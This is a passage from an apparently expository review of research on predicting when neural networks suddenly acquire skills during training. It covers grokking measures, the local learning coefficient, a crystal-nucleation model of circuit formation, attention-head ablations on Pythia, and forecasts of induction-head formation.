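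Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the sum at the five key frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them, while a network that relies on rotation should fail.

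| Stage | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was therefore moving from memorised answers to the rule for about 8,000 passes while its training and test losses stayed flat. According to Nanda and colleagues, the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised solution. So a score can also stay flat when the needed components largely work but something else in the network overrides them.

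Grokking differs from the plateaus that Jermyn and Shlegeris set out to explain, but the two are related. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training pairs, test loss no longer lagged behind training loss, and both dropped sharply partway through training.

The measures could not have predicted the jump in the run they were applied to, because calculating either one requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by reverse-engineering the network after training. They say the analysis took a lot of manual work, the measures apply only to small networks on this task, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. A falling restricted loss shows that the circuit is growing, but not how far it has to grow before behaviour changes.

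### Measures that do not require a known circuit

Other measures avoid the need to know the answer first. One of them is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same result. It measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

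V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. With one parameter and a loss of w², reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the allowed range 10 times narrower, so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range becomes only 3.2 times narrower, and λ = 1/4. A low coefficient means that the parameters have a lot of freedom to move without raising the loss much.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated this coefficient throughout training, both for transformers learning ordinary language and for transformers learning to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages, most of which coincided with interpretable changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour.

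This helps researchers find the parts of a run worth studying without a list of skills. But a coefficient that changes at the same time as behaviour cannot be used to predict a jump, and researchers cannot tell from the change which skill is forming. Wang and Murfet later moved from detecting such changes to causing them in the *Patterning* experiment on induction heads.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) proposes finding the main directions among the last 10 to 30 parameter updates and tracking the gap in strength between the dominant directions and the rest. The paper reports that this gap changed before every grokking event observed, in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay but only 1 of 24 without it.

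That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. A measure that only responded to weight decay could produce almost the same count. A better test would use runs with the same weight decay, only some of which grok, and count false alarms as well as hits.

Kumar's test on small teacher-student networks comes closer to measuring the components. It refits the output layer to the student's most important input directions. The test uses the student and its training data but not the teacher, so one could run it during a plateau. In a model of an infinitely wide network, Kumar proves that the student's directions can match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its starting value. A large fall in loss after refitting would then show that the student has already learned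 the features, but not when ordinary training will start to use them.

### Does the wait depend on the missing components?

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, makes the most ambitious attempt at prediction. It is an unreviewed preprint by a single independent researcher. It treats the formation of a circuit like the formation of a crystal, which starts when enough molecules happen to line up. The proposed rate is

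J = N · ν · σ · e^(−βK) − D

where N is the number of places where the circuit could form, ν is how often training makes an attempt, σ is how strongly the data favour the circuit, K is the number of components that still have to fall into place, β is the cost of each, and D is the rate at which partly built circuits are lost.

The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of missing components because their probabilities multiply. Suppose each missing component is right in one attempt out of ten, independently of the others, and nothing carries over to the next attempt. Three missing components then take 1,000 attempts on average, and five take 100,000. If the network could keep each component once it was right, three would take about 18 attempts and five about 22. The theory therefore depends on the network keeping no partial progress between attempts.

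It also implies that components already in place don't affect the wait. A five-component circuit with three missing should take as long to complete as a three-component circuit with nothing built. Dong tested this on a parity task, where the answer depends on several bits and any smaller set of them gives no information. Dong had small transformers learn some of the bits one at a time, then trained them on the full task.

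| Bits in the full task | Bits learned beforehand | Bits missing | Median steps to learn the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5,412 |

The four-bit task took 1.37 times as long as the three-bit task, and the five-bit task took 1.19 times as long. But when nothing was built beforehand, the wait grew about thirteenfold over the range of circuit sizes. Each condition had only 8 to 16 seeds, and the 95% intervals for the three medians all overlap between 1,275 and 8,050 steps. The results are therefore compatible with equal waits or with moderate differences between them.

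The task design could also have hidden an effect of task size, because the relevant bits all came from a window of five positions. The three-bit task has ten possible sets of three positions, the four-bit task has four once one bit is known, and the five-bit task has only one once two are known. The network therefore had less to search in larger tasks. Dong acknowledges that the small window limits the results. In the hardest conditions, one more missing bit made learning harder by a factor of 2.1 with the five-position window and 3.9 with a six-position window.

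The experiment supports the idea that the missing components determine the wait, whether or not they improve steadily. Even a perfect result would not show that the jump depends on a lucky attempt, because the number problem has the same pattern and nothing in it is random after the start. If two of its five parameters are already at 1, the other three follow exactly the three-parameter equation. Their product reaches 0.5 after 99 units of time, compared with about 333,000 if all five start at 0.01. The leap theory of Abbe and colleagues also ties the wait to the number of new variables that a network must find together.

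### What the ablations on Pythia measure

Dong next tested whether real circuits give partial credit by removing one attention head at a time from Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and measuring how much of a capability remained. The experiment covered seven capabilities, including copying, counting and subject-verb agreement, at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000. The comparison used 32 combinations of model, checkpoint and capability in which at least two heads were each necessary.

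If each of K components contributed an equal share, removing one would leave 1 − 1/K of the capability, or 50% for two components and 83% for six. Removing a necessary head left a median of 17%, while removing a random other head left 100%. All 32 results fell below this partial-credit prediction, but only 22 met the stricter standard Dong had set in advance, that at most 25% of the capability remain.

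This result is partly circular. Dong defines a circuit's components as the heads whose individual removal destroys the capability, so we should expect little of the capability to remain after removing one of them. The comparison with random heads confirms that these heads matter, but the selection method already ensured that.

An all-or-nothing score can also exaggerate the loss from removing a head. Suppose the log-odds of the correct token in a two-way choice start at −4 and each of two heads adds 3, for a total of +2. Without one head, the total is −1, so the answer changes from right to wrong even though the two heads contribute equally and neither depends on the other. Dong avoided this problem in six of the 32 cases by using a continuous margin.

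A finished circuit can need all of its components even if the network built it in steps that were each useful. Ablating a finished network therefore shows which components it needs now, but not whether it had to learn them together. The clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues give more direct evidence about training because they changed which components were available while the network learned the others.

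Ablation also stops working as a way to count components once a skill has several copies. At the last checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models, copying accuracy stayed at about 0.95 whichever head Dong removed. Researchers therefore have to count the components soon after the jump, so the count is hard to use for predicting that jump.

### Forecasting induction from an earlier head

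The forecast avoids some of these problems by using a known component that an induction circuit needs, a head that attends to the previous token. Dong recorded the steps at which the best previous-token head and the best induction head each reached a score of 0.5. In five Pythia models, the second step was 1.241 times the first. With that ratio fixed, forecasts for six other models had a median error of 5%, and all six errors were within the 25% limit set beforehand.

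This is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. The result on OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training data, was also close, with a ratio of 1.244. Random heads gave a median error of 42.5%. An even earlier forecast, based on a single attention score at step 512, had a median error of 12.8%.

However, five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text, and they closely resemble the models used to fit the ratio. A useful test would compare the forecast with simply reusing the date of the jump in each model's closest counterpart.

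A 5% error also makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of the predicted time has already passed when the forecast becomes possible. If the previous-token head reaches its threshold at step 1,000, the forecast for induction is step 1,241. A 5% error is then about 62 steps, or a quarter of the 241 steps that remain. Even if the remaining wait were completely random with an average of 241 steps, the median error would be about 153 steps, which is only about 12% of the forecast step number.

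The dates are also estimates. After step 512, Pythia's next checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so Dong had to interpolate between them. The median error ranged from 4.4% to 13%, depending on the threshold and interpolation method.

Dong presents the forecast as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that skills appear at random times. They could both be right if the previous-token head forms at a time that varies from run to run and induction follows after a fairly regular delay. The forecast starts only once the previous-token head has formed, so it doesn't predict when that head will form.

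The ratio also suggests that coupling is much weaker in these models than in the toy models. In Dong's equations, a circuit with K components takes e^(β(K−1)) times as long to appear as its first component. The ratios for induction and for indirect object identification both give a β of about 0.23, so each extra component multiplies the wait by about 1.26. On the parity task, an extra component multiplied it by at least 11. Other ways of measuring β in real models gave values up to about 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7.

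Dong explains the difference by saying that most of a real circuit forms in useful stages, leaving only a small joint step at the end. Its formation would then be more like a staircase than a product of many small numbers. A β of 0.23 also weakens the comparison with a rare event, because it corresponds to each component being right in 79% of attempts.

### When the relevant data arrive late

A forecast can also fail because the training data change. Dong trained a Pythia model with 70 million parameters on plain text, then added passages with repeated tokens, which are easier to predict using induction. When the passages were included from the start, the model learned induction after about 506 steps. It took 1,108 steps when they were added after 600 steps of plain text, and 1,115 when they were added after 1,200. After 3,600 steps of plain text, the model failed to learn induction within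 another 4,400 steps. Larger models could train on plain text for longer and still learn induction.

The validation loss fell smoothly during the wait and did not reveal the growing difficulty. Dong found that the attention heads had settled further into fixed patterns. Resetting only the query and key matrices allowed all six tested models to learn induction, while resetting only the value and output matrices helped none of them. This supports the explanation that the plain text had left unavailable the heads that could have learned the new pattern.

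The step counts do not apply to ordinary pretraining, because these runs processed far less text per step than the original Pythia training, in which the same models do learn induction from ordinary text. The experiment still shows that a skill can be absent for a reason that makes it *less* likely to appear later. However, the model that had stopped learning induction did learn it when repeated passages made up more than about 70% of the mix.

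### Steady progress or a rare event?

How precisely one can predict the time of a jump depends on what happens during the plateau. If the components grow steadily and the law of growth is known, one can predict the time from a good measurement of their current size. In the three-parameter number problem, the remaining wait is about 1/w, where w is the current value of each parameter. If w has reached 0.02, about 49 units of time remain, and a 10% error in w changes the forecast by about 10%. In principle, the forecast improves as the jump approaches.

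If a jump is triggered by a rare event that is equally likely at every step, we can predict the distribution of jump times but not when a particular run will jump. Suppose the average wait is 1,000 steps. The chance of a jump within the next 51 steps is then 5%, and the chance of waiting more than about 3,000 steps is also 5%. These odds are the same for a run that has already spent 5,000 steps on the plateau as for one that has just reached it.

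Barak and colleagues' argument about parity supports steady progress, since the gradient slightly favours the correct bits from the start. But in a single batch, this signal is much weaker than the sampling noise. In the earlier example with four secret bits out of 31, it took about 80,000 examples for the signal to match the noise, or 1,250 steps with Dong's batches of 64. If the network keeps the small gains from each step, they add up and the jump becomes predictable. The jump instead depends on a chance run of favourable steps if noise or competing training erases those gains first.

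The spread of waiting times gives some evidence about which of these happens. Dong trained networks from 60 seeds on each version of an artificial task and calculated a number that is 1 when waits are memoryless and larger when they are more regular. It was about 220 for an easy version and between 1.2 and 1.3 for the two hardest, so both accounts may be right, for different tasks. In Dong's earlier work, the number was about 80 when every step used the full dataset and fell towards 1 with small batches, which suggests that the choice of examples caused much of the randomness.

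In the hardest versions, where the network was supposed to add three or more earlier tokens, it found a shortcut that needed only two. Dong discovered this with test sequences on which the shortcut fails, and withdrew the estimate of how much training time each component adds, which relied on these runs. The waiting times still measure how long a solution took to appear, but not how long a known number of components took to line up. A test can therefore date the appearance of a different mechanism from the one it was meant to detect.

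Another result in the same preprint fits steady progress better. In networks that learned circuits of increasing depth, runs that were slow at one stage tended to be slow at the next, with a correlation of 0.89, whereas independent random waits would be uncorrelated. Something about each run, such as its starting weights, seems to have affected its speed across stages.

Dong's use of the mathematics of rare events also rests on the unproved assumption of mixing, which means that training moves through the available states during the plateau fast enough that, before the jump occurs, its state no longer depends on where it started. Mixing would make the waits memoryless, but memoryless waits do not prove mixing. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, cautions more generally that the data and the learning rate change during training, so the rules that govern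 it change too. The chance of a jump would then be at best approximately constant over a short stretch.

To test whether a plateau reflects steady progress or a memoryless wait, one could copy a checkpoint from the middle of the plateau many times and continue training each copy with the examples in a different order. If progress is steady, the copies should jump at similar times, and copies made later in the plateau should jump sooner after copying. If the wait is memoryless, the jump times should vary widely, and copies made late should wait as long on average as copies made early. Each set of copies should come from a single checkpoint, because different starting weights can spread out the jump times even when progress is steady.

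Researchers could also measure the components in each copy. If the copies whose components have grown most jump first, the growth helps to predict the jump. If the measurements differ but don't predict which copies jump first, the components may be growing without determining when the jump happens. Repeating the test with larger batches would show whether sampling noise is responsible for the timing.

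### Testing a model while it trains

Checkpoints need to be close enough together that some fall between when a component forms and when the behaviour that uses it appears. For induction, Dong's ratio of 1.241 puts this gap at about a quarter of the training time before it. Saving a checkpoint each time the step number grows by 10% would put at least two in the gap, and would take about 25 checkpoints to cover steps 500 to 5,000. Saving only when the step number doubles could miss the gap.

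It also helps to test more than the final answer. Patching experiments by Baherwani and colleagues got a skill out of a checkpoint that failed the ordinary test, so a failed test does not establish that most of the skill is missing. Another option is to train a copy of each checkpoint briefly on the skill and measure how quickly it learns. Because isolated subcircuits learn quickly once the others are in place, faster learning at later checkpoints would suggest that components are forming. The late-data experiment shows that learning can also slow down as the network loses its ability to learn the skill, so one should compare several checkpoints.

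Training with several seeds shows how much results vary between runs, which checkpoints from a single run cannot show, however many there are. If a skill is absent in all of ten independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another run has it at the same point in training is still 26%. Large models are usually too expensive to train ten times. Smaller models trained on the same data can show how much the time at which the skill appears varies, but the chance of learning it may change with model size, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' counting task.

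A skill's long absence in a single training run is weak evidence that it will stay absent. Suppose a skill has not appeared in 10,000 steps and its chance of appearing is the same at every step. At 95% confidence, the chance that it will appear could still be as high as 26% in the next 1,000 steps and 95% in the next 10,000. If the skill is growing steadily but undetected, the risk could be higher still, because it would rise as training continued. If the developer changes the training data, even an accurate estimate from the earlier steps may no longer apply.
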